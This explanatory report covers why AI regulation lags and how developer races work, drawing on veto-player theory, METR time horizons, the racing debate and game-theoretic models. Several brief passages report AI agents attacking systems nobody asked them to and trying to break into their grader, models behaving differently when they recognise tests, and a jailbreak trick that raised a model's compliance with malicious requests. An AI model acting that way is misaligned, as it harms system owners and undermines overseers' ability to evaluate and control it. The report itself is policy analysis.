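Within a country, a proposal often has to get past several institutions. In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis used that term for any person or body whose agreement is necessary to change a policy. Suppose a law on AI testing needs the approval of five veto players, and each approves with a probability of 80 percent in any given year. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all five approve in the same year is

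0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.33.

If all five must approve in the same year, the expected wait is 1/0.33, or about three years, even though each is strongly inclined to approve. The wait falls to about 1.9 years if approvals carry over from year to year, and to 1.25 years if the five always decide alike. The same vetoes can stop a bad law, which is one reason some people value them.

In Tsebelis's theory, the distance between veto players matters as much as their number. Suppose the law requires three months of testing before a release. One chamber of the legislature would prefer two months and the other four. The first rejects any increase and the second rejects any cut, so the law stays as it is. Now suppose a more capable generation of models leads the chambers to prefer five and eight months. Both prefer five months to three, so the law can change.

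Legislatures that usually take years to act can do so within days in a crisis. In September 2008 the US House of Representatives rejected a $700 billion rescue of the banks. Stock prices plunged, and the House passed a revised version four days later. Lawmakers feel no such pressure over a danger that nobody has experienced yet.

### A war of attrition over who pays

Veto players who all want a law may still disagree about who should pay for it. *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?* (1991), by the economists Alberto Alesina and Allan Drazen, explains why governments let debt and inflation grow for years before they make reforms that everyone knows are coming. It models the delay as a war of attrition, in which two groups each wait for the other to give in, and whichever gives in first pays the larger share of the cost. Neither group knows how much the delay is hurting the other, so each has a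 reason to hold out longer.

For AI, the two sides might be the developers that train models and the companies that build products on them. Both might accept a liability law as long as the other side bears most of the liability. In a simplified version, each side knows the other's costs. The side that gives in pays $8 billion and the other pays $2 billion, so winning saves a side $6 billion. Each month without a law costs each side $0.5 billion in lawsuits and lost customers. Holding out for another month is worthwhile if the chance that the other side gives in during that month is more than 0.5/6, or about 8.3 percent.

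In the equilibrium where both sides behave alike, each gives in at that rate, and the dispute lasts six months on average. Each side then expects to pay $5 billion for the law, the average of $8 billion and $2 billion, plus $3 billion for the delay. The total is $8 billion, the same as it would have paid by giving in at once, so on average neither side gains from holding out.

An externality makes the wait longer. If most of the harm falls on the public, so a month's delay costs each side only $0.1 billion, the average wait rises to 30 months. The two sides lose no more than before, but the public goes without protection for five times as long.

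### Too early to know, too late to change

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that delay matters because a late rule often works less well than an early one. The problem, known as Collingridge's dilemma, is that people can easily change a technology while it is new but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many people and businesses depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

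Manufacturers began using chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators around 1930, partly because these gases were much less toxic and flammable than the alternatives. Scientists first warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, and by then refrigerators and spray cans all over the world contained them. Governments were still able to agree in 1987 to cut production, although acting late was costly. It helped that a few companies made most of the CFCs and could sell substitutes.

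Both halves of the dilemma are already visible with AI. Early tests can miss harm that appears only in use. In a study described by Bengio and colleagues, researchers trained models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models. Later, when hospitals, banks and other businesses rely on the same few models, fixing a fault can disrupt all those businesses. If a developer lets anyone download a model, control can become difficult on the day of release, because nobody can recall the copies.

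### How far AI moves while a law is in progress

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, produces the time horizon, the best-known measure of how quickly AI is improving. METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks and estimates the task length at which the model would succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon is not how long a model can work on its own. It is also not a sharp limit. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

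*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. If that trend held through a three-year legislative process, the horizon would double ten times, growing by a factor of about 1,000. In January, METR (2026) reported a slower long-run trend, with a doubling every six or seven months.

| Doubling time | Growth during a one-year process | Growth during a three-year process |
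|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 10-fold | 1,000-fold |
| 6 months | 4-fold | 64-fold |
| 7 months | 3-fold | 35-fold |

Growth compounds, so a legislature that finished in one year instead of three would face a tenfold change instead of a thousandfold one.

The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than any one model's horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to allow for failed human attempts and uncertain completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, whereas a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But if the doubling time were 10 percent longer than 3.6 months, the horizon would grow about 550-fold over three years instead of 1,000-fold.

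Nobody knows whether the trend will last three years. In November 2026, the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours, and 1,000 times that is more than 13 years of full-time work. In the January note, METR calls speculation about the effects of such long horizons "fraught". METR's tasks are self-contained, while most human projects that last for months require people to work together.

### What the time horizon does not show about danger

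A thousandfold longer time horizon would not make AI a thousand times as capable, let alone a thousand times as dangerous. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analyzed the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR warns that doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work people can hand over to AI. It also found that horizons for using a computer visually were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks.

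Ordinary work is messier than the tasks in METR's tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's results with data from inside two companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as those at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. If that gap stayed constant, real work would reach the estimated horizons 18 or 19 months later at the current doubling time, well within a three-year legislative process. But Naam finds the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the estimates between June and October 2026. The factor of 1,000 would then greatly overstate how much AI's usefulness at work changes while a law is in progress.

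METR also tests tasks that require judgment, such as designing evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, though newer models had improved within a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar".

Danger also depends on who can use a model, what safeguards it has and whether it pursues goals that nobody intended. A model with a short horizon could still give a terrorist one crucial piece of advice, and good supervision might keep a model with a long horizon from doing much harm.

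### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues say lawmakers face an "evidence dilemma" in deciding when to act, because AI improves quickly while evidence about its risks arrives slowly. Acting early may entrench rules that do not work, while waiting for more evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Rules can also become hard to change, as Collingridge worried the technology would.

Bengio and colleagues give the example of training compute thresholds, which miss improvements that come from using more compute to answer questions. Suppose a law covers models trained with more than 100 units of compute. A developer could train a model with 90 units, let it use more compute on each answer, and match the performance of a model above the threshold without being covered by the law. The law would still cover the largest training runs, but the threshold would become a less reliable guide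 to which models are the most capable.

Some of the missing evidence already exists inside companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but outsiders cannot check them against that evidence. Competition can therefore lengthen regulatory lag by giving companies a reason to hide what lawmakers need to know. Greater openness might not settle the question quickly, though, since much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

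### Rules that can adapt

Lawmakers can adopt a rule against a suspected danger now and repeal it if research shows that the danger isn't real. Suppose the rule would cost developers $2 billion a year and prevent $10 billion of harm a year if the danger is real. The chance that it is real is 30 percent, and a year of research will settle the question. In the first year, the rule would prevent an expected $3 billion of harm, for an expected net benefit of $1 billion. If lawmakers can act on the research, they will keep the rule in the second year only if the danger is real. That gives them a 30 percent chance of an $8 billion net benefit, which is worth $2.4 billion.

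| Choice | Expected net benefit over two years |
|---|---|
| Permanent rule now | $2.0 billion |
| No rule until the research is finished | $2.4 billion |
| Rule now, then keep or repeal it after a year | $3.4 billion |

Waiting is better than a permanent rule in this example, but a rule that lawmakers can revise is better than either. This assumes that lawmakers will repeal the rule if the danger turns out not to be real, but veto players can slow a repeal just as they can slow a new law. A rule that expires unless the legislature renews it avoids this problem, but a single veto player can end a useful rule by blocking its renewal.

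A legislature can also let an agency update details such as a compute threshold. American agencies have had less room to do this since 2024, when the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. Liu proposes triggers, so that evidence of a particular change would lead to a prompt response, such as a formal review or aid for affected workers. Liu defines a lag as ending only with a concrete step of this kind, not with a public statement or a preliminary consultation.

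Several AI developers have made similar "if-then" commitments to adopt particular safeguards once a model reaches a particular level of ability. A law could do the same, which would save lawmakers from having to negotiate after the evidence arrives. Unlike rules based only on training compute, it would apply however a model gained its ability. But someone has to detect the ability first, and the law would not make that happen sooner. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognize tests and behave differently in them, which makes detection harder.

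### Laws that already apply

Comparing a three-year legislative process with a doubling time of 3.6 months leaves out the laws already in force. Fraud is a crime whether the fraudster writes the emails or has an AI model write them. Negligence law requires reasonable care, and courts can decide what that means for a new technology without a new statute. Liu accepts that governance lag "does not imply a regulatory vacuum". The European Union's AI Act is also binding, although some of its requirements for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 or August 2028.

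Existing law has gaps, however. Liability depends on tracing the harm to a developer, and Bengio and colleagues note that this is harder when several companies share responsibility for a product. Product safety rules do not show officials which tasks AI has taken over, so they would not reveal the change in Liu's warehouse.

Courts also mostly act after harm has occurred. This is often good enough for fraud, because a judge can order the fraudster to repay the victim. But no court could compensate people for human extinction, and a regime that had seized permanent power would control the courts. Lawmakers therefore have the strongest reason to act in advance against these dangers, even though they cannot use earlier cases to estimate the likelihood of either one.

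## The case that rivalry, a clear leader or slow law can reduce danger

Some people who expect AI to become very powerful want their own country to race, because a country that holds back may lose its lead to one that does not. Others want companies to compete harder, or want legislatures to wait because a law passed in advance can be wrong. Some of these others hold their view because they expect AI to change the world slowly.

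### A wide lead as time for safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early and influential case for racing in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to bring a century of military progress in less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years in AI could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological lead in the Gulf War of 1991. The coalition's weapons were 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, and it destroyed one of the world's largest armies in a 100-hour ground war, losing 292 people to Iraq's 20,000 to 50,000. Aschenbrenner warns that a dictator with such a lead in AI could dominate other countries and use obedient robot police to stay in power permanently.

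A lead also gives a developer time for safety work. In the middle of the takeoff, a developer may need to stop for six months or move much of its compute to safety research. Aschenbrenner argues that a country two years ahead can use part of its lead this way, while a country two months ahead cannot. The race model by Armstrong and colleagues supports this, since doubling the lead in that model doubles the precautions the leader can take without falling behind, up to complete safety.

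Aschenbrenner calls a safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that by the time both governments take the danger seriously, they will also see that each could win everything by sprinting to superintelligence. He would rather have the United States enforce safety rules from a position of strength, as it did when it offered other countries peaceful nuclear technology in return for not building bombs.

The American government has made leading in AI a goal. In the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), President Trump calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" as a matter of national security. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) argues for a lead on safety grounds as well, because with a rival close behind, companies would feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments would hesitate to regulate. It claims that tighter export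 controls and a crackdown on Chinese copying of American models could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

Anthropic also argues that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading ones had published any safety test results. In an American government test, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests that used a common trick for getting around safeguards, while American models complied with 8 percent. Anthropic competes with these companies and would gain from restrictions on them.

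In a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei said that a country can stay ahead either by accelerating or by holding back its rival, as export controls do. He suggested that with a two-year lead, the United States might spend six months making its own systems safe. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) summarizes his September 2026 essay as arguing that democracies can slow down only by the size of their lead, because Chinese projects would overtake them if they slowed any more. Amodei rejected a pause again in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

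All this assumes the lead is at least as long as the safety work takes. In May 2026 Anthropic put the American lead at "at least several months". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replies for the AI Futures Project that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any lead the United States has. The group wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate a joint slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume research, but only as fast as it had to.

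The leader also has to use its lead to work on safety. If three American companies are a year ahead of China but only a month apart, none of them can pause alone for six months without falling behind the others. Amodei therefore wants companies in democracies to coordinate, and he notes that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. Governments may not protect the lead either. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of Aschenbrenner's forecasts, finds that commercial deals and looser export controls differ from the security response he expected.

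A lead in AI may not deter aggression. Bauschard points out that a better model does not by itself produce drones, which also require minerals, factories and engineers. Chinese leaders who expected an overwhelming American advantage might also act against Taiwan or attack the American AI effort before it was too late. This is Powell's commitment problem again. A lead long enough to give the leader time to pause may also frighten a rival into attacking.

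### Why racing may not serve the racer

*Against racing to AGI*, by the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, replies to the case for racing on its own terms, by asking what is good for the country that races. They identify four assumptions behind racing:

- Developers can build AGI soon.
- Whoever controls it first can dominate everyone else.
- A country's security depends on who that is.
- Some rival is racing or soon will be.

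If all four hold, the contest looks like a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then revise its payoffs in two steps.

| What a country does | Payoff according to supporters of racing | After counting the added risks | After doubting the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back, as its rival does | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Races, as its rival does | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

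The first revision reflects the effect of speed on safety research. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models, or use it for safety work, before the next one replaces it. Much safety research also measures how dangerous a model is, which is of little use to a developer that cannot risk stopping. And making AI do what its developers intend would not prevent a war or a dictatorship. Preventing those takes laws and agreements, which faster AI progress does little to speed up.

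Supporters of racing argue that stronger models help safety research, both as better subjects for experiments and as researchers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this may be true, but argue that in a race, models at each level of ability would still do less safety work before stronger ones replaced them.

The second revision reflects doubts that a country can achieve domination, which may require being many generations ahead, not one. A lead that large is hard to keep, because a rival can sabotage the leader's project or steal its models. Analysts generally place AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where only the top level withstands the best-funded state attackers. If self-improving AI opened a large gap very quickly, the leader would also be more likely to lose control of it, in which case no country would have won. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American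 Competition for the Soul of AI* also considers it unlikely that either the US or China will keep a lead large enough to spread its values unchallenged.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy after both revisions, but this is true only because two payoffs are tied. If its rival holds back, a country gets 3 whether or not it races. If the rival races, the country gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is therefore never worse, and it is better whenever the country has any doubt that its rival will hold back. They warn against relying on the exact numbers, but this result depends only on how the payoffs rank.

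Their case therefore also depends on the claim that a country's restraint makes its rival less likely to race. If the rival had a 20 percent chance of holding back when the country raced, racing would be worth 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4. Holding back is worth three times the probability that the rival also holds back, so it is better if restraint raises that probability above about 47 percent. Treaties and deterrence could raise that probability further, and cooperation could have benefits the table omits.

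Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not take a position on what to do about a rival that is certain to race. In 2025 they thought no such race was under way, since governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between countries, and developers released many advanced models openly. They disagree with Aschenbrenner largely about whether how fast China develops AI depends on how fast America does.

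### Competition that punishes unsafe products

The investor Marc Andreessen argues for rivalry between companies in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He wants large companies to build AI as fast as they can, startups to be free to challenge them, and open-source AI to spread without restriction. He expects competition to make AI available to everyone instead of leaving it with a few owners, because a company makes the most money by selling to as many people as possible. Governments and companies could then use the same technology to defend against criminals and hostile states.

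Customers may also punish carelessness. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give self-driving cars as an example. Waymo built a good safety record and expanded. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020, two years after its fatal crash in Arizona. In 2023 a robotaxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis the following year.

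Regulators imposed some of this punishment. California suspended Cruise's permits and said the company had misrepresented safety information. The Uber case also supports both sides, because competitive pressure contributed to the crash, which then damaged the business.

In his November essay, Amodei describes a different kind of market pressure, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When people join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few candidates do so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for the company in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the whole field. He now wants legislation that limits the speed of AI progress, so even a prominent advocate of this kind of competition does not think it is enough.

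Competition improves safety when the harm is visible and frequent, and when buyers can tell who caused it. If a careless developer has a 50 percent chance of a visible accident each year, its customers will probably soon find out that it is careless. If it has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, it has about a 90 percent chance of going ten years without one. During those years it looks as safe as its careful competitors, and it is faster and cheaper. The case for spreading AI widely similarly depends on defenders gaining at least as much from it as attackers do. That may hold for software, where the same tool can find a flaw and help fix it. It is less likely to hold for biological weapons, since a vaccine takes much longer to distribute than a virus takes to spread.

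### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor argue more broadly that institutions have more time than the speed of AI research suggests. They distinguish four stages: inventing better AI methods, developing products, using those products, and changing organizations to benefit from them. Each stage has its own pace, and the last ones depend on how quickly people and institutions can change.

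Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent for slow adoption is electricity. Factory owners at first replaced one large steam engine with one large electric motor and gained little. Productivity rose decades later, after they rebuilt their factories to give each machine its own motor. Adoption also tends to be slowest where mistakes are most serious, as in hospitals, because AI there has to be reliable and regulators have to approve it. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect people to keep control of AI and spend more of their time supervising it.

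They recommend policies that help society withstand failures of any kind. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few trusted developers, because this would concentrate power and make everyone depend on those developers' safeguards.

In November 2025, before the rapid progress of 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with members of the AI Futures Project, who expect much faster change. It set out what would and would not count against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI is a normal technology. Both sides thought AI would soon reach top scores on most existing tests while still failing at some everyday tasks, so high scores in 2026 are consistent with that view. But they also agreed that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if developers built and deployed it in the near future, and that governments should watch for a secret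 surge of AI improving itself.

AI that helps build its successors is a more serious challenge to their view than any test score. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly for this reason. In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a reply to Anthropic's paper, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding accepts that such self-improvement could make AI different from earlier technologies. But he notes that when OpenAI built a software product without any handwritten code, its engineers still had to reorganize their work, and for a time they spent every Friday cleaning up after the AI. That supports the idea that organizations have to adapt, although this team adapted within months, while factories took decades.

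Ding and Anthropic also disagree about how quickly armies will adopt AI. Anthropic expects a government to put a new military AI capability into use "in weeks, not years". Ding found that electricity changed militaries over decades, mainly through communications, transport and logistics rather than spectacular weapons. Both could be right about different uses, since an army can install a program that finds software flaws much sooner than it can reorganize its supply lines.

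Slow adoption protects people only if dangerous uses of AI have to go through the same slow process as useful ones, and some do not. In a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, a group of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. As Amodei describes it, they also tried to break into the system that graded their work. The damage was minimal, but the agents could do this without any hospital or bank adopting them first. Criminals can also use AI without a regulator's approval. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore stronger for lost jobs and gradual disempowerment, which require AI to spread through the economy, than for a cyberattack or a loss of control inside an AI company.

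### Rules that protect incumbents

If institutions do have time, a hasty law may do more harm than a late one. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz argue in *The Little Tech Agenda* (2024) that bad policy is the greatest threat to startups, and that large companies use regulation to keep competitors out. For example, if a law required tests and paperwork that cost every developer $20 million a year, the cost would be 0.2 percent of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion and 40 percent for one that earns $50 million. The law could leave the large company better off if it drove the small one out of business. Andreessen and Horowitz invest in startups, so they have a financial interest in this argument, as large developers have in the opposite one.

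The writer Cory Doctorow, a left-wing critic of large technology companies, has a similar worry about giving artists a new right to control whether developers train AI on their work. He opposes the right in *Copyright Won't Solve Creators' Generative AI Problem* (2023) because he expects publishers and studios to make artists sign it away as a condition of getting paid, so the big companies would end up with it. Horowitz wants lighter regulation of startups, while Doctorow wants governments to break up monopolies and give workers more bargaining power.

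Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, provides some evidence. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied more than 27,000 websites. In the week after enforcement began in May 2018, the sites used 15 percent fewer outside technology suppliers for European visitors. Sites were more likely to keep the largest suppliers, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17 percent. Most of the overall effect was gone by the end of the year, but it lasted in advertising, the area that regulators examined most closely.

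Laws can also preserve a mistake. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 required a person to walk ahead of every self-propelled road vehicle with a red flag. Parliament wrote the rule for heavy steam engines but kept requiring someone to walk ahead until 1896, when much lighter cars already existed.

Lawmakers can spare startups much of the burden by exempting them. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that the governor vetoed, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Andreessen Horowitz, the two investors' firm, still opposed it, arguing that it would discourage large developers from releasing open models that startups build on. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it too, which suggests that its main effect would not have been to protect them from competition. The argument about incumbents is therefore strongest against rules with high fixed costs and no exemption for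 small companies.

A speed limit could also favor incumbents, because it could preserve the current ranking even if compliance cost nothing. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow, and objects to letting the industry police itself. But Karpf also considers a race between a few unregulated companies "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". Policymakers could respond to the risk that incumbents might write rules for their own benefit by having fewer rules or by having someone else write them.

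### When permanent harm makes slower adoption better

Delaying a new technology can be worthwhile even though people wait longer for better medicine and cheaper goods. Arguments against early regulation often consider only the wait. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, models a technology that makes every industry more productive but might turn out to be dangerous. If it does, some of the industries that have adopted it cannot stop using it. In the model, society becomes more confident that the technology is safe the longer it goes without a disaster, so the best policy is usually to adopt it slowly at first and then faster.

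As a simplified example, suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the technology is dangerous and, if it is, a 30 percent chance each year that a disaster reveals this. The chance of a disaster in the first year is then 6 percent. In offices, a disaster would do ten times as much damage as a year of use brings in gains. The expected damage is therefore 0.6 of a year's gain, and offices should adopt at once. In hospitals, the damage would be 50 times a year's gain, which makes the expected damage three times the gain, so hospitals should wait. After four years without a disaster, the chance that the technology is dangerous has fallen to 5.7 percent. The expected damage in hospitals is now 0.85 of a year's gain, so they should adopt too.

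If hospitals bore only a fifth of the damage, they would face the same 0.6 as offices and adopt four years too early. A tax on all AI use would not solve this, because in the first year any tax high enough to stop the hospitals would also stop the offices, which should go ahead. Acemoglu and Lensman similarly find that a rule that treats all industries alike helps but is generally not enough.

They also find that faster growth is a reason to adopt a technology more slowly if the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity. Adopting a year earlier gains one year of benefits, while permanent damage continues every year afterwards. At a 5 percent discount rate, damage that starts at $1 billion a year has a present value of about $33 billion if it grows by 2 percent a year, and $100 billion if it grows by 4 percent.

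The result depends on harm being permanent and on society learning about the danger while most industries wait. Industries would have much less reason to wait if they could always return to the old technology, and waiting would teach society little if only widespread use would reveal the danger. Even without a law, hospitals might wait, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, and then regulation would add little. The model covers how quickly industries adopt AI. It does not show how quickly developers should build stronger AI systems, which may be dangerous before any industry uses them.

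## Does the danger of a shared catastrophe make rivals slow down?

In some recent models, rivals who would all suffer from a catastrophe become more careful as the danger grows, while in others the size of the catastrophe makes no difference. A simple example shows why the results differ. Companies A and B can each deploy a powerful AI system. Whoever deploys first wins a prize worth 100, but the system has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in which each company would lose *D*.

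Suppose A is sure that B will deploy anyway. Going first is worth 90 − 0.1*D* to A, because it wins the prize 90 percent of the time. Going second is worth −0.1*D*, because A gets no prize but still suffers any catastrophe that B causes. Going first is better by 90 for any value of *D*.

Now suppose B will wait if A does, and that waiting keeps both safe and is worth 40 to each. Going first is worth 90 − 0.1*D* to A on average, so A waits once *D* exceeds 500. If *D* is 1,000, A would lose 10 on average by going first and gain 40 by waiting. The technology is just as dangerous when B won't wait, but in that case waiting doesn't protect A.

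### When the loss cancels out

The finance researcher Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, builds on the case where the rival will deploy anyway. Two players race to deploy AGI. If *V* is the value of the prize, *p* the probability that the system is safe, and *I* an investment cost that only the first to deploy pays, then

going first is worth *pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I*,

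going second is worth −(1 − *p*)*D*.

The expected loss, (1 − *p*)*D*, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Each player wants to go first whenever *pV* exceeds *I*. Tan calls this the "cancellation effect".

The loss still determines whether a deployment is worth making. Suppose the system is safe with a probability of 90 percent, the investment costs 9 and *D* is 1,000. Each player wants to go first if the prize is worth more than 10, but going first has a positive expected value only if the prize is worth more than 121. Tan calls the range between 10 and 121 the "suicide region". With a prize of 100, a player expects to lose 19 by going first and 100 by going second, so it rushes to deploy even though it expects a loss. If *D* doubles, the suicide region stretches from 10 to 232. More deployments then have a negative expected value for the player that makes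 them, but each player still wants to go first whenever the prize is worth more than 10, so the larger loss doesn't prevent any deployments.

Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. As in the example's second case, both countries stay safe if neither strikes first. The damage from a nuclear war therefore counts only against striking, and the prospect of a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

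The danger can even speed up a player that believes it is more careful than its rival. If a player thinks its own system is 90 percent likely to be safe and its rival's only 80 percent, it expects to lose 200 by going second. It would deploy even if the prize were worth nothing, because it would expect to lose only 109 by going first. Tan calls this extra incentive a "saviour premium" and sees it in public statements by the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

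### Liability, prize-sharing and warning shots

A liability that falls only on the player that deploys does not cancel out. In the example, a liability of 1,000 for an unsafe system would raise the threshold for deploying from 10 to 121, so a player would deploy only if the prize covered its own expected loss from a catastrophe. Tan recommends a liability of 2*D*, or 2,000, because the rival also loses 1,000 in a catastrophe.

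Nobody could collect the money after a catastrophe that killed everyone. Tan therefore wants developers to post collateral in advance and to lose it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. Tan concedes that nobody could post twice the cost of a global catastrophe, though smaller sums would still deter some deployments. The collateral may not have to be that large, because under the 2*D* formula the developer pays only if its system turns out to be unsafe, which happens 10 percent of the time in the example. If deploying without a certificate always meant losing the collateral, 200 would deter the developer as much as a 10 percent chance of losing 2,000.

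Sharing the prize reduces the advantage of going first, and an even split removes it. In the example, the player that comes second would need about 48 percent of the prize for both players to wait as long as their joint interest requires. A treaty could promise this share, but Tan also assumes that the winner will dominate the loser in every field. The loser could not then force the winner to share, so the promise has the same commitment problem as a promise not to abuse a military advantage.

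Inspections help for a time, because a player can take its time while it knows its rival is far from finished. But when the race is nearly over, a player that sees it is about to lose might deploy an unsafe system at once. Tan would therefore combine inspections with prize-sharing.

Tan expects that a smaller disaster, or "warning shot", would not frighten rivals into cooperating, as many people hope, because it would mainly raise their estimates of *D*, which cancels out. It would even accelerate the race if each player thought its own system was safer than the other's. A disaster could also make the players less confident that their systems are safe, but this would have little effect. If *p* fell from 90 to 50 percent, each player would still want to go first once the prize was worth more than 18. Tan accepts that a disaster would matter if it led governments to impose liability or prize-sharing.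 It might also convince each player that the other would now wait, but the model does not include that possibility.

Tan assumes that systems become safer the longer developers work on safety. But when one player holds back, its rival deploys at that same moment, so holding back gives no one more time for safety work.

### When rivals keep pace with safety

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models rivals that can react to each other's restraint. Two companies choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed. The safety threshold is the highest capability AI can reach without any risk of disaster, given what safety researchers know so far. It rises steadily at a fraction *g* of full speed. Once the more advanced company's AI is above the threshold, the risk of disaster at each moment (the hazard rate) can increase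 with the distance above it. A disaster would end both companies' profits.

Racing means developing at full speed. Two companies that are level with each other at the threshold pace by developing at speed *g*, so that they never rise above it. If they are already slightly above the threshold, they pace by pausing until safety research catches up.

Whether joint pacing pays more than joint racing depends on how fast profits grow. At full speed, a company's own progress raises its profits at a rate of *α* a year, while its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate, *β*. Each company's profits therefore grow at *α* − *β* if both race and at *g*(*α* − *β*) if both pace. Both discount future profits at a rate *r*. A hazard rate *λ* has the same effect as extra discounting, because there are no profits after a disaster. If current profits are 1 a year,

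joint pacing is worth 1 / (*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*)),

joint racing is worth 1 / (*r* + *λ* − (*α* − *β*)).

Joint pacing is worth at least as much if its denominator is no larger than the other one:

*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*) ≤ *r* + *λ* − (*α* − *β*), which gives *λ* ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*).

The left side is the danger the companies avoid by pacing, and the right side is the growth in profits they give up. The real hazard may rise during a race, so *λ* is the "effective hazard", the constant rate that would reduce the value of the race by as much as the real hazard does.

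This condition determines which outcome the companies would prefer if they decided together. Pacing becomes an equilibrium at the same hazard, (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), because each company immediately sees when the other speeds up and can do the same. Speeding up would therefore lead to a joint race, so a company gains nothing by it if joint pacing is worth more. Below that hazard, each company would rather race, whatever its rival did.

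Racing remains an equilibrium up to a higher hazard, (1 − *g*)*α*. Suppose a company is at the threshold and its rival is slightly behind and will always race. If the leader slows to speed *g* until the rival catches up, it avoids the hazard for a while but gives up (1 − *g*)*α* in growth. The rival's progress hurts the leader equally either way, so *β* does not matter. Above this hazard the leader would slow down, so both companies racing in every situation is no longer an equilibrium.

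In this example, *α* is 60 percent a year, *β* is 40 percent, *g* is one half and *r* is 25 percent. The discount rate is high because the model requires it to exceed the growth of profits in a race. The two limits are then hazards of 10 and 30 percent a year. Values are in years of current profit.

| Hazard while racing | Joint pacing is worth | Joint racing is worth | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
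| 5% a year | 6.7 | 10 | Racing |
| 12% a year | 6.7 | 5.9 | Pacing or racing |
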